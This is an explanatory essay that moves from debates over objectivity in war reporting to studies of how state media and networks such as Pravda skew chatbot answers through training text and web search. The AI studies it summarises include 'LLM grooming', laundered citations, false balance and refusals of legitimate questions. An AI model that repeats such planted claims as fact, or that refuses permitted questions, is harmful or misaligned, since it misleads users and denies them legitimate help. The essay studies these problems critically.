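The most recent round of the dispute involves the phrase "moral clarity", which American conservatives took up in the 1980s in connection with Ronald Reagan's politics. In June 2002 George W. Bush told graduating officers at West Point that moral clarity had been essential to winning the Cold War and that the war on terror needed the same firmness. That year William J. Bennett, a former education secretary, published *Why We Fight: Moral Clarity and the War on Terrorism*. People who tried to explain terrorism as a response to American actions risked being accused of moral weakness. The philosopher Susan Neiman later wrote that the phrase was so closely tied to Bush that only his defenders wanted to use it.

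In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, *The New York Times* published an article by Senator Tom Cotton calling for troops on the streets. Wesley Lowery, a reporter who had won a Pulitzer Prize at *The Washington Post*, responded on Twitter by calling "both-sides journalism" a "failed experiment" and saying he wanted an industry that "operates from a place of moral clarity". Ethics Alarms' *Unethical Quote Of The Day*, a hostile blog post, reproduces these words, which made him the best-known critic of objectivity.

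The essay Lowery published in the *Times* later that month was more moderate. He asked journalists to be accurate, to seek out people they disagreed with and to stop using euphemisms such as "officer-involved shooting", which hides the fact that a police officer shot someone. He also argued that mostly white newsrooms had decided what counted as neutral by imagining a white reader. In Mosaic Theory's *On journalistic "objectivity"*, written six years later, he says that he never proposed replacing objectivity and that critics took one sentence out of a long thread. He is right about the essay, but the tweet did say that the old way must go, so the critics' reading is understandable.

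Cohen objected that moral clarity "can easily mean there is only one truth", with punishment for anyone who departs from it. Tom Rosenstiel, co-author of a standard textbook on journalism, worried that reporters might come to trust their own opinions more than honest inquiry. Columbia Journalism Review's *Objectivity isn’t a magic wand* (2020) covered the exchange.

The history of the phrase supports this worry. Bush's supporters used it for a war that Lowery's supporters mostly thought a disaster, and both groups were sincere. So were Karadžić and Mladić when they told Cohen that Serbs were the victims. People can evidently feel certain about right and wrong and still get the facts wrong. In 2003 Saddam Hussein was clearly a murderous dictator, but that was no evidence either way about whether he had restarted his nuclear programme, and if anything it made the claim easier to believe.

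None of this counts against plain language once the facts are known. Courts have established that Bosnian Serb forces murdered thousands of men and boys at Srebrenica, and a reporter who used softer wording would be less accurate. But the phrase "moral clarity" gives a reporter no way to judge when the facts are that well established.

### The defence of objectivity, and how much the two camps share

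Martin Baron edited *The Washington Post* when Lowery worked there, and the two clashed over what reporters could post on social media. In a speech in March 2023, Baron defended objectivity as a discipline that requires reporters to ask questions, listen to the answers and keep an open mind. In CommonWealth Beacon's summary of his view, the method is objective, not the journalist. He pointed out that journalists expect objectivity from judges, prosecutors and doctors, and investigate when they don't find it. A year later, according to Harvard Gazette's *Warning for journalists* (2024), he told a Harvard audience that some reporters think they know the answers before they start, and called this a problem for the profession.

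The comparison with judges sets a demanding standard for reporters. A judge hears lawyers for both parties under strict rules of evidence, gives written reasons and can be overturned on appeal. Objectivity in a courtroom depends much more on these procedures than on the judge's open mind. A correspondent on deadline has far fewer checks, with only an editor and perhaps a second source.

A. G. Sulzberger, the publisher of *The New York Times*, prefers the word "independence" to "objectivity". He defends independence in his May 2023 essay *Journalism's Essential Value* and defines it as a commitment to follow facts wherever they lead. He also rejects the idea that reporters should try to fix the world as well as describe it (Michigan Public, 2023). Outlets with a point of view need not agree, but he thinks that role is wrong for the *Times*.

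Leonard Downie, who had also been executive editor of the *Post*, reached a different conclusion. In January 2023 he and Andrew Heyward, a former president of CBS News, published *Beyond Objectivity*, a report based on interviews with more than 75 editors, reporters and other experts. Many of them had stopped using the word "objectivity". Kathleen Carroll, who used to run the Associated Press newsroom, said she had avoided it for decades because it raised the question of whose standard was meant. Downie and Heyward urged newsrooms to hire more diverse staff, state their values and explain their decisions to the public. They did not propose relaxing fact-checking. Their aim was "the best obtainable version of the truth", an old phrase of the Watergate reporters Carl Bernstein and Bob Woodward that Lowery also uses.

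The camps therefore agree on much of the method. Baron, Sulzberger, Amanpour, Lowery, Downie and Heyward all want reporters to test claims, listen to people they dislike and say so when the findings favor one side. The New Republic's *The Blind Spots in Marty Baron’s Case for Objectivity* complains, with some justification, that Baron defends ideals his critics already accept. The critics object that newsrooms don't live up to those ideals. Dean Baquet, a former executive editor of the *Times*, understood Lowery to be making this objection.

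Both camps also claim Walter Lippmann. Lowery (2023) took the title *A Test of the News* from Lippmann and Charles Merz's 1920 study of how *The New York Times* had covered the Russian Revolution. The paper reported at least 91 times that the Bolshevik government was about to fall. Lippmann and Merz concluded that its reporters had seen "not what was, but what men wished to see". The reporters had trusted the State Department and Russian exiles because they wanted the Bolsheviks to lose. Lowery correctly reads this as an attack on reporters who defer to officials, but it applies equally to reporters who are sure which side deserves to win.

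Lowery and Baron still disagree about who counts as impartial. Lowery would judge reporters only by their published work and let them say what they like elsewhere. He notes that the Associated Press dismissed a reporter named Morris Watson in 1935, supposedly for lacking objectivity, and that the Supreme Court later upheld a finding that he was really dismissed for organising a union. Baron's newsroom restricted what reporters posted, on the theory that readers who see a reporter's opinions will distrust the reporting. Both positions rest partly on guesses about readers, and more careful reporting would not settle the disagreement.

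### Peace journalism

The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung thought that ordinary war reporting was biased towards war because it covers battles and leaders, treats a conflict as a contest between two sides, and skips the causes. He proposed *peace journalism* as a corrective. Its advocates Jake Lynch and Annabel McGoldrick define it as choosing what to report, and how, in ways that give the public a chance to consider and value non-violent responses to conflict. In practice, reporters would look for more than two parties, ask what each one needs as well as what it demands, and report peace proposals from people outside government. When covering a summit between Israeli and Palestinian leaders, for example, they might include the Parents Circle, a group of bereaved families from both peoples.

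Some of this is simply better reporting. Looking beyond official spokesmen is a good way to counter indexing, and any explanation of a war should include its causes.

The usual objection is that peace journalism swaps one agenda for another. In an online debate that Prospect described in 2004, the BBC foreign correspondent David Loyn argued that reporters must keep trying for the truth even if they can never fully reach it. Lynch replied that journalists are "always already involved", like it or not. Even if they are, it does not follow that they should choose stories for their effect on peace. A proposal that neither army takes seriously deserves little coverage, however admirable it is. Some wars go on because one party wants territory and thinks it can win, and a reporter trained to look for unmet needs on every side might be slow to notice this.

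Opponents of detachment agree on little else, as the war in Bosnia shows. Bell wanted Western governments to use force against one party. A peace journalist in his place would have looked for ways to end the siege of Sarajevo without force, and would have been wary of dividing the parties into villains and victims. Both approaches reject neutrality as a pose, but they could have led to opposite reports from the same street in the city.

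### Facts, roles and duties

Much of the confusion in this dispute comes from mixing claims about what reporting does, what reporters' jobs require and what decency requires.

Claims about what reporting does are empirical, so researchers can check them against archives, audience studies and later investigations. Bennett claims that coverage follows the debate among politicians, and Hammond claims that reporters excused Croatian expulsions. Experiments on false balance tested a third claim, that equal treatment misleads readers. Kent's count of "Serbs" and "Croats" shows how much the results of such checks depend on what researchers decide to count.

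Professional claims concern the rules for a particular job. Little thought that the *Guardian* could campaign for intervention and the BBC, which the public pays for, could not. Neutrality also has practical uses in a war zone. In 2002 the Yugoslavia tribunal tried to make Jonathan Randal, a former *Washington Post* correspondent, testify about an interview with a Bosnian Serb politician. Its appeals judges ruled that he need not, and set a high bar for summoning war correspondents in future. They reasoned that commanders would stop talking to reporters, and might target them, if they saw them as future witnesses for the prosecution. Reporters who chose to testify, as the *Guardian*'s Ed Vulliamy did, accepted that risk because they thought it their duty. (An assistant has no checkpoint to get through, so how much of this applies to one is a separate question.)

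The claim that neutrality towards atrocity makes a reporter an accomplice is a moral one, so research on readers cannot prove or refute it. Robert Fisk, a long-serving Middle East correspondent, wrote in The Independent that reporters should be "neutral and unbiased on the side of those who suffer". His examples include Israeli children killed by a Palestinian bomber in a pizzeria and Palestinians massacred in Beirut by Israel's Lebanese allies, so he applied the principle to both Israelis and Palestinians. A reporter who accepts this principle still has to find out who did the killing.

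On 5 February 1994 a mortar shell killed more than 60 people in Sarajevo's Markale market. UN investigators examined the crater and could not at first determine which side had fired it. Almost ten years later, the tribunal found that the shell had come from Bosnian Serb positions and that the attack was deliberate. A reporter who blamed the Serbs that afternoon would have been right, with good general grounds, since Serb guns had been shelling the city for almost two years. But the reporter would have had the same grounds, and written the same story, if the shell had come from somewhere else.

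## How state media enter training text, and why the language of the question changes the answer

A language model learns from whatever text its developers collected and can't visit a war zone to check it. Much of that text comes from the public web, where governments publish a great deal, usually for free. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies that trace government text from newspapers to chatbot answers. Five of them concern China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department sends newspapers scripts to print, which makes its influence unusually easy to trace.

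The researchers linked 530,694 newspaper articles to such scripts and added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's doctrines. They call all of these articles "state-coordinated media" rather than "propaganda" because people also use the word "propaganda" to discredit media they oppose.

### From newspaper scripts to chatbot answers

AI companies rarely reveal their training text, so the researchers first searched CulturaX, an open collection of web pages of the kind developers commonly use. Of its nearly 190 million Chinese-language documents, 3.1 million (1.64%) shared long stretches of wording with the state-coordinated articles. The share was higher among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, ranging from 3% to 24% depending on the leader or institution, while documents about football and the weather stayed near the average. Chinese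 Wikipedia, a body of text of similar size, produced only a twelfth as many matches.

12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Other websites had copied the rest, so a developer who blocked official sites would still collect most of the material.

The second study tested whether commercial models had been trained on it. The researchers gave GPT and Claude models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The researchers also checked that these phrases were not simply easier to guess, since official prose is full of set formulas.

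A model might memorise phrases without its answers reflecting the views in them, so the third study tested the effect of state media by experiment. Researchers further trained copies of Llama 2, an open model from Meta originally trained on very little Chinese text, on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about similar topics, or on ordinary Chinese web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while a copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country. The shift was largest in Chinese, followed by languages that share characters with it, such as Japanese.

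If commercial models learned from similar text, they should favour Beijing more in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated the answers to hide the original language, then asked nine research assistants which answer in each pair was more favourable. The research assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose it 52.8% of the time, close to chance. Tests with a model as the judge gave similar results for larger models, up to 88.2% for Claude Opus.

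The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that real people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. In about half of the political requests to ChatGPT, users asked it to write something, such as a school essay. Any slant in that writing can spread further when users share it under their own names.

Last, the researchers looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, and asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions in English and in the local language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the local-language answers favoured its government. In the freest countries, the answers in the two languages were similar, or the local-language ones were slightly more critical. The pattern disappeared when the questions were about the United States or China, so the explanation isn't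 simply that models are politer about all governments in some languages.

### How strong the chain is

Waight and colleagues accept that no single study is decisive and that each result has other possible explanations. The comparisons between languages do not change the training text, so they cannot separate the effect of state control from the views of people who write in Chinese and like their government. The Llama experiment does change the training text, but Llama was trained on the scripted articles last, and models tend to be influenced most by the text they are trained on last. Nobody outside the companies knows how closely this resembles commercial training. The researchers also captured only some of the text that the Chinese state influences, and they could not count the articles that censors prevented.

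The experiment is therefore good evidence that state-written text can change a model's answers. It is much less certain how much of a commercial chatbot's slant comes from such text, though the press-freedom pattern is hard to explain without this effect.

The audits were also old by the time the article appeared in May 2026. The researchers had run them between November 2023 and early 2025, on models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They then repeated the main tests on current models for the article's companion site. Across 38 countries, the less press freedom a country had, the more answers in the local language tended to favour its government compared with answers in English (a correlation of −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). Every current model still favoured Chinese leaders and institutions more in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed far more of the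 memorised phrases, as one would expect of larger models.

### Why the researchers call it laundering

Someone who reads a claim in Xinhua, China's state news agency, can see that it comes from the government and judge it accordingly. When a chatbot trained on that text repeats the claim, it may use the same even tone as for everything else, with no sign that the claim came from the government and no link to the source. Waight and colleagues compare this process to laundering because it hides the source. It can happen even when the claim is true, and nobody has to intend it.

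The researchers think state media's influence on AI models has so far been mostly indirect and unintended. But governments now have a reason to seek that influence deliberately, as some networks of websites already try to influence search results. State media also often leave their articles free to read, while independent newspapers put theirs behind paywalls. *The New York Times* is suing to stop AI companies from using its articles without payment. If such publishers succeed in withholding their work, state media will make up a larger share of the remaining training text.

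Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, tells readers to expect their chatbots to parrot propaganda. This slightly overstates the findings, because the judges compared pairs of answers, and an answer can be more favorable to a government than its English counterpart without repeating any official claim.

### The Ukraine war in 112 languages

Those studies asked about leaders and institutions, not about a war. Chupilkin's September 2026 study had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate twenty statements about the Ukraine war in 112 languages. Each model scored every statement ten times in each language, for 67,200 scores in all. The statements came in pairs. In one pair, one statement said that NATO's expansion bore substantial responsibility for the full-scale war, and the other said that Russia's expansionist foreign policy did.

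For each language, Chupilkin took the average agreement with the ten pro-Russian statements and subtracted the average agreement with the ten pro-Ukrainian ones. A score of −100 would mean complete agreement with the Ukrainian side and complete rejection of the Russian side, and +100 the reverse.

| Language of the question | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.49 |
| Swedish | −53.87 |
| Russian | −44.97 |
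| Mandarin Chinese | −42.72 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.31 |

Even in Russian, the models' answers favoured Ukraine on balance. Answers in Mandarin were slightly closer to the Russian side than answers in Russian, so the models were not simply repeating each government's line in its own language. The Mandarin result fits one finding from the China studies, in which several models treated Russia and North Korea more favourably when the question was in Chinese.

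Chupilkin then gave each country the average score of its official languages and compared these scores with what people and governments there think of the war. Countries with more Russia-leaning scores tended to have more favourable public opinion of Russia (a correlation of 0.569 across 35 countries) and to give Ukraine less support in UN votes (0.384 across 183). They also tended to give less aid to Ukraine relative to the size of their economies (−0.707 across 41 donors). Statistically, the language scores account for about half of the variation in aid but only about 15% of the variation in UN votes.

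These correlations do not show that propaganda caused the differences. Poles may write sympathetically about Ukraine because they sympathise with it, and a model trained on Polish text would pick that up even without an information campaign. Translation may also have contributed, since software both translated the statements and checked the translations, and nobody independently confirmed that the statements meant the same thing in all 112 languages.

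The Sango results need particular caution because little text exists in the language. A model that handles a language badly might give lukewarm scores to every statement, which would pull the balance towards zero and look like sympathy for Russia. This explanation is much less plausible for Russian or Mandarin, in which the models have plenty of text to learn from. For Sango, Chupilkin cites a report by UN experts about Russian private military and security contractors supporting the army of the Central African Republic, where the language is spoken, and calls such overlaps suggestive.

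### Death tolls that depend on the language

Agreement scores measure opinions, but Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) tested factual answers in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*. They asked GPT-3.5 how many people were killed in each of 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds. They asked each question 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language of the people attacked.

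GPT-3.5 gave death tolls for Israeli strikes that were on average 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and tolls for Turkish strikes that were 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish. It was also more likely to deny that a strike had happened, or to describe a different event, when asked in the attacker's language. Counting those answers as zero deaths widens the average gap to more than 50%. When asked in Turkish about Turkish airstrikes, it often described how the PKK, a Kurdish militant group, had killed 13 Turkish citizens in a cave. Its answers about Israeli strikes mentioned dead children six times as often in Arabic as in Hebrew, and used "terrorist" more than six times as often in Hebrew as in Arabic.

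GPT-3.5 did not give the true death toll even when asked in the victims' language. For the strikes on Palestinians, Steinert and Kazenwadel looked up what Arabic newspapers had reported at the time. The newspapers' death tolls agreed with an international database of conflict deaths, while GPT-3.5's were too high in both languages, probably because the model mixed up little-known strikes with famous, deadlier ones. In the Turkish press, they found a death toll for only one of the 50 Turkish strikes. A press can evidently distort a model's answers by leaving deaths unreported, even if it prints nothing false.

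GPT-3.5 is long out of date. A smaller test of GPT-4, with ten strikes from each conflict, showed the same pattern, but the percentages can't be assumed to hold for current models. An assistant with web search would probably look up the strike, and its answer would depend on which pages it found.

### The same facts, opposite verdicts

Smirnov (2026), in *The Language You Ask In*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 a document that Ukrainian civic groups had published in May 2019, just after Volodymyr Zelensky became president. It listed "red lines" that they warned him not to cross. Smirnov asked the model to analyze the document, using equivalent questions in Russian and Ukrainian.

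Both answers got the basic facts right, such as who had signed and that Zelensky had won 73% of the vote. But the answer in Russian called the signatories a "quasi-elite" and accused them of limiting an elected government's sovereignty, much as Russian state media do. The answer in Ukrainian called them a professional civic elite and treated the document as an ordinary democratic check on power. Each answer relied on a defensible theory of democracy, but Smirnov considers neither neutral.

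This example is vivid but weak evidence, because Smirnov held only one conversation in each language, and a chatbot can give different answers to the same question on different days. Repeating each conversation 50 times, as Steinert and Kazenwadel did with their questions, would show how much of the contrast comes from the language.

### Chatbots and Russian disinformation

In other tests, researchers asked chatbots about known Russian claims. In January 2026 the EU-funded project Policy Genome published an audit in which six chatbots answered seven questions in English, Ukrainian and Russian. One question was whether the massacre in Bucha, where Russian troops killed Ukrainian civilians in 2022, had been staged.

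Samokhodskyi (2026), the project's founder, writes in *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok were accurate in 86 to 95% of their answers and never endorsed propaganda. Samokhodskyi considers 5 to 19% of their answers falsely balanced. Grok, for example, said that who provoked the conflict "depends on one's perspective", according to Nilsson-Julien (2026) in *Russia's war in Ukraine*. The Chinese model DeepSeek was accurate in English and Ukrainian but used Kremlin terms, such as "special military operation" for the invasion, in 29% of its Russian answers. Alice, an assistant from the Russian company Yandex, endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its Russian answers and refused to answer 86% of the questions in English.

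The audit asked only seven questions in each language, so 29% is two answers and 86% is six. The difference between Alice's Russian and English answers is too large to dismiss as chance, but DeepSeek's result rests on two answers and might not recur in a longer test.

Samokhodskyi also made a screen recording of Alice answering a question in English about Bucha. Alice correctly said that Russian forces were responsible, but seconds later a refusal replaced the answer. A separate filter probably removed it. The underlying model produced the accurate answer, so its training had not taught it to deny the massacre, at least in English, although the headline of Samokhodskyi's *I tested Russia's AI* says that Alice has been "trained to lie". *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, in which Samokhodskyi sets out the method, says that the audit is not meant to prove intent. Still, the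 recording is stronger evidence of intent than any of the percentages, because somebody had to build the filter.

A model built for one side's speakers may not resist the other side's propaganda. *Friend or Foe* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compared Google's open model Gemma 3 with three versions that other developers had trained further. Lapa and MamayLM were meant for Ukrainian users and Saiga for Russian ones. On each of ten subjects, the models had to divide 100% between an internationally recognised account and a Russian one. When asked in Russian for a careful analysis, they gave the recognised account the following average shares.

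| Model | Intended users | Share for the recognised account |
|---|---|---|
| Lapa | Ukrainian | 50.5% |
| Gemma 3 | General | 70% |
| MamayLM | Ukrainian | 77.5% |
| Saiga | Russian | 78% |

Kamińska and Klynina call this a paradox, because the Ukrainian-oriented model, Lapa, did worst and the Russian-oriented one, Saiga, did best. But MamayLM, which also serves Ukrainian users, did almost as well as Saiga, so the weakness may be specific to Lapa. Kamińska and Klynina did not inspect either model's additional training text, but they suspect that Lapa's contained little political argument and that Saiga's included Russian-language writing that rebuts these claims.

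The widest gap concerned the claim that Ukraine has a Nazi regime. Saiga gave the recognised account 95% and Lapa gave it 30%, though both listed much the same facts about Ukrainian elections and the far right. Saiga labelled the Russian arguments as propaganda, while Lapa presented them as respectable history. Small changes in the question also changed the answer. When Gemma had to rank the arguments in Russian, it wrote that the evidence for a distinct Ukrainian nation was much stronger, but gave that position 35%, compared with 75% in a more casual conversation.

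The models disagreed less about heavily documented events. All four gave 75% to the recognised account of Russia's annexation of Crimea when asked for an analysis in Russian, and Lapa never went below 60% on the massacre in Bucha. Kamińska and Klynina attribute this to the large amount of international documentation in the training text. This is plausible, but a model that puts 60% on a well-documented massacre is still badly wrong. The test also forced the models to give percentages, which few users would ask for.

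### Which answer is biased?

A difference between a model's answers in two languages does not show which answer is wrong. Researchers often use English as the baseline because it dominates training text. Waight and colleagues found the same link with press freedom when they used Spanish or Chinese instead, which supports the pattern but does not show that the English answers are accurate. English-speaking countries have their own wars and official lines. A model trained on American newspapers from early 2003 would probably have overstated the case that Iraq had banned weapons.

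Answers to factual questions have to be checked against evidence from outside the model. For the airstrikes, this check showed that the Hebrew and Arabic answers were both biased, in different ways. The Hebrew answers too often denied that a strike had taken place, and the Arabic answers exaggerated the death toll the most.

Many of Chupilkin's statements have no such standard to be checked against. No investigation could establish that the correct level of agreement with "Western sanctions are justified" is 70 rather than 45. A Swede and a Russian receive different assessments without knowing it, but the scores alone can't show which answer, if either, is distorted.

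Using only English does not provide a neutral standard either. *Propaganda Signals in LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which several models received neutral English statements about the Ukraine war. The models leaned different ways, and each kept its leaning when the instructions changed. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026), which used 36,000 prompts, the language of the question had the most effect on subjects related to China, especially sovereignty and human rights. On American government and foreign policy, whether a model came from the United States or China was the better predictor. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) reports that models from different regions made different moral judgements about political figures, as did the same model in different UN languages. Whether a model counts as unbiased therefore depends on whose idea of the middle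 it is compared with.

### Would it help to make the languages agree?

A company could remove the gaps by having its system translate each question into English, answer it there and translate the answer back, or by training the model until its answers matched. Waight and colleagues warn that this would remove only "a visible symptom" of the influence. In their repeated tests, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers about China strongly favoured the government in both Chinese and English, and were the most favourable among nine current models in each language. Someone who looked only for differences between the two languages could easily miss this.

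Suppose a strike killed six people, and a model gives a death toll of nine in Hebrew and fourteen in Arabic. If the developer trains it to answer eleven in both languages, the answers will be consistent but still almost twice the true number. Bilingual users will also lose the discrepancy that could have alerted them to a problem. Relying on English alone would exclude useful sources, such as the Arabic newspapers that had counted the dead correctly.

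Still, the number of people a missile killed does not depend on who is asking, so an assistant should give everyone the same figure. It has more room to adapt judgements to the reader. Smirnov raises the possibility that ChatGPT was adapting its analysis to its readers, some of whom might find the other side's vocabulary loaded. An assistant can reasonably explain different background to a Russian and a Ukrainian, but it should not tell one that the signatories are usurpers and the other that they are watchdogs. It could give both readers both interpretations and say who holds each.

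Differences between a model's answers in different languages are most useful as a sign of possible error. Developers can ask the same question in many languages and, where the answers differ, check them against the evidence. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests in English alone give an incomplete picture of a multilingual model. To correct an error once developers find it, Kamińska and Klynina suggest training on extensive documentation of the facts from many sources. That could work for Bucha, which investigators have documented in detail, but it would do little for an airstrike known only from one local newspaper's report.

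## How propaganda enters through web search

An assistant that can search the web can use text that wasn't in its training data. If a local newspaper reports an airstrike in the morning, the assistant can find the article that afternoon. It can also find the attacking army's press release, and any websites that have copied it without naming the army as the source.

### From a question to a list of links

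The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which rates websites for their risk of spreading disinformation, gives an example in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). It asked two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine's Dnipropetrovsk region. Russia's defence ministry had announced the village's capture in July 2026, but according to GDI, Russia had not taken control of it.

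The assistant first turns the question into one or more searches that the user doesn't see. The wording matters because "Volnoye", the Russian form of the name, may lead to Russian pages more readily than to pages that use the Ukrainian form.

A search engine ranks the pages it finds, partly by how well they match the query and partly by signs of reliability, such as links from other sites. If only a few pages mention a village, even a poor page can rank near the top, and copies of one article can fill several of the results.

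Next, the system takes passages from the top pages and gives them to the model with the question. A passage can leave out the outlet's name or the sentence that attributes the claim to the ministry, even when the full page includes them.

The model then writes a summary, which can turn "the ministry said its units had liberated the village" into "Russia has taken the village". GDI asked Mistral the question eight times. Mistral sometimes said it had found no evidence of a capture, sometimes attributed the claim to the ministry, with or without a warning, and sometimes stated it as fact. Claude attributed the claim to the ministry and added that every report it had found came from Russian state media.

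Finally, the system attaches links, which show where a page is but not who first wrote the text. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes how ChatGPT cited an Azerbaijani website's copy of an article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, alongside verified sources in a list about alleged Ukrainian war crimes. The links can also be incomplete. Claude searched in two ways during GDI's test, and only one of them produced citations. According to research described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries had no support in the cited pages.

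### How often assistants cite Russian state sources

In 2025 Maristany de las Casas and his colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek 15 questions about the war in Ukraine. They asked each question in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, which gave 300 answers. Nearly 18% of the answers cited a source that ISD attributed to the Russian state. These sources included official government pages, outlets such as RT and Sputnik, and websites with hidden ties to Russian intelligence.

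The researchers wrote three questions on each of five topics: a neutral one, a biased one and a "malicious" one that demanded material to support a fixed opinion.

| Wording | Example (on war crimes) | Answers citing Russian state-attributed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Are people committing war crimes in Ukraine? | 11% |
| Biased | Why hasn't NATO condemned Ukraine's war crimes? | 18% |
| Malicious | A journalist asks for a list of war crimes by Ukrainians | 24% |

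Each percentage is based on about 100 answers, so the difference between neutral and biased questions could be due to chance, but the difference between neutral and malicious questions probably isn't. ChatGPT cited the most Russian sources, and cited them almost three times as often for malicious questions as for neutral ones. Grok cited about the same number however the question was worded.

"Malicious" is a harsh label for some of these questions. One asked for a list of abuses of Russian prisoners by Ukrainian forces. UN human rights monitors have documented such abuses, so a journalist could legitimately ask for that list. Another asked for examples of Ukrainian recruiters grabbing men off the street, which has also happened. It matters whether the assistant answers from UN reports or from RT, and ISD's count measures that, but it doesn't measure whether the answers were correct. The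 count also favours assistants that refuse to answer, because a refusal cites no sources. Gemini, which cited the fewest state sources, sometimes refused biased or malicious questions as unsafe.

The results also varied by topic. Almost a quarter of the answers about military recruitment cited a state-attributed source, while answers about refugees did so least often. Language mattered much less than in the studies of training text. Of the 60 answers in each language, 12 cited such a source in Spanish and in Italian, and 9 did in French and in German. However, ISD did not ask questions in Russian or Ukrainian.

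### A front organisation that looks like a charity

Many readers recognize RT by name as a Russian state outlet. The Foundation to Battle Injustice is harder to identify because it presents itself as a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Russian mercenary company Wagner, founded it in 2021, and the EU and the United States have both sanctioned it.

Researchers at the British think tank Demos asked five models, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral, questions in English, German and French based on 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported in July, in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, that all five sometimes cited the foundation favourably. In 16.6% of answers, the models endorsed its claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. In another 30.9%, they discussed the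 subject without telling the user that the source was under sanctions, and in 52% they rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

When asked about rumours that Ukraine was processing its dead soldiers into meat products, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini cited one of the foundation's articles as supporting evidence. Few newspapers have probably published a denial, since few had any reason to mention the rumour.

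OpenAI replied that it had retired the model and had offered it only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral said that Demos had tested a raw model rather than its finished assistant. These are fair objections to using 16.6% as an estimate of what ordinary users see. The percentage also depends on the questions, which all came from the foundation's own articles.

Across 3,000 answers, the models cited the foundation's material through 437 different links. Miller (2026), who led the research, calls this "synthetic laundering" in *AI Manipulation* because it makes a single source look like many. Miller also notes that 98% of the pages Demos checked let AI systems extract unlimited text. This is not strong evidence of a plot, since common website software can grant similar permission by default. The copies matter more, because a model that treats each site as an independent source will be most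 confident in the claims that were copied most often.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, is the best-known suspected attempt to reach AI systems through volume. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, or almost 10,000 a day, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The sites republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, often in translation, and have no original content.

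Hardly anyone seems to read the network's sites. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the network appeared to be aimed at chatbots rather than people (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). It called this "LLM grooming", after large language models.

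A month later NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and reported that the chatbots repeated them about a third of the time. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes NewsGuard's conclusion that the network was deliberately infiltrating what chatbots retrieve.

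The articles could also reach models through training. Many developers use training text from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, found Pravda pages in the archive (*Pravda in the pipeline*, 2026) and considers the network "almost certainly" intended to shape the answers of certain models. Developers filter what they take from the archive, though, so a page in it may not reach a finished model.

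### Flooding or data voids?

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) doubt that the flood explains much. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, they criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for lumping together answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. In their own test in April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, with four repetitions in each city.

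Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four of those 34 used the site to support a false claim. About a third of the other 30 presented it as part of the "conflicting reports", the kind of false balance that misled readers in the newspaper experiments.

The researchers' main evidence is the kind of question that produced Pravda citations. Five questions from NewsGuard produced 14 of the citations. Another five, which closely followed obscure Pravda stories, for example about biological laboratories in Armenia, produced the other 20. Three questions about well-known falsehoods that major news outlets had already debunked produced none. The researchers argue that if flooding worked, Pravda links would turn up for all kinds of questions, but they turned up where there was little else to find. ISD found only two Pravda links in 300 answers, which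 is consistent with this argument.

This is good evidence against the idea that Pravda has taken over chatbots' answers in general, but weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation. Only three questions covered well-known falsehoods, and nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. More importantly, a flood of pages should have its greatest effect where nothing competes with it, so both theories predict Pravda links on obscure subjects. An article in Lawfare describes data voids as something propagandists exploit. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network exploiting voids would concentrate on obscure stories, while Pravda copies everything. But copying everything takes little effort, and some of the copied stories will fill data voids anyway.

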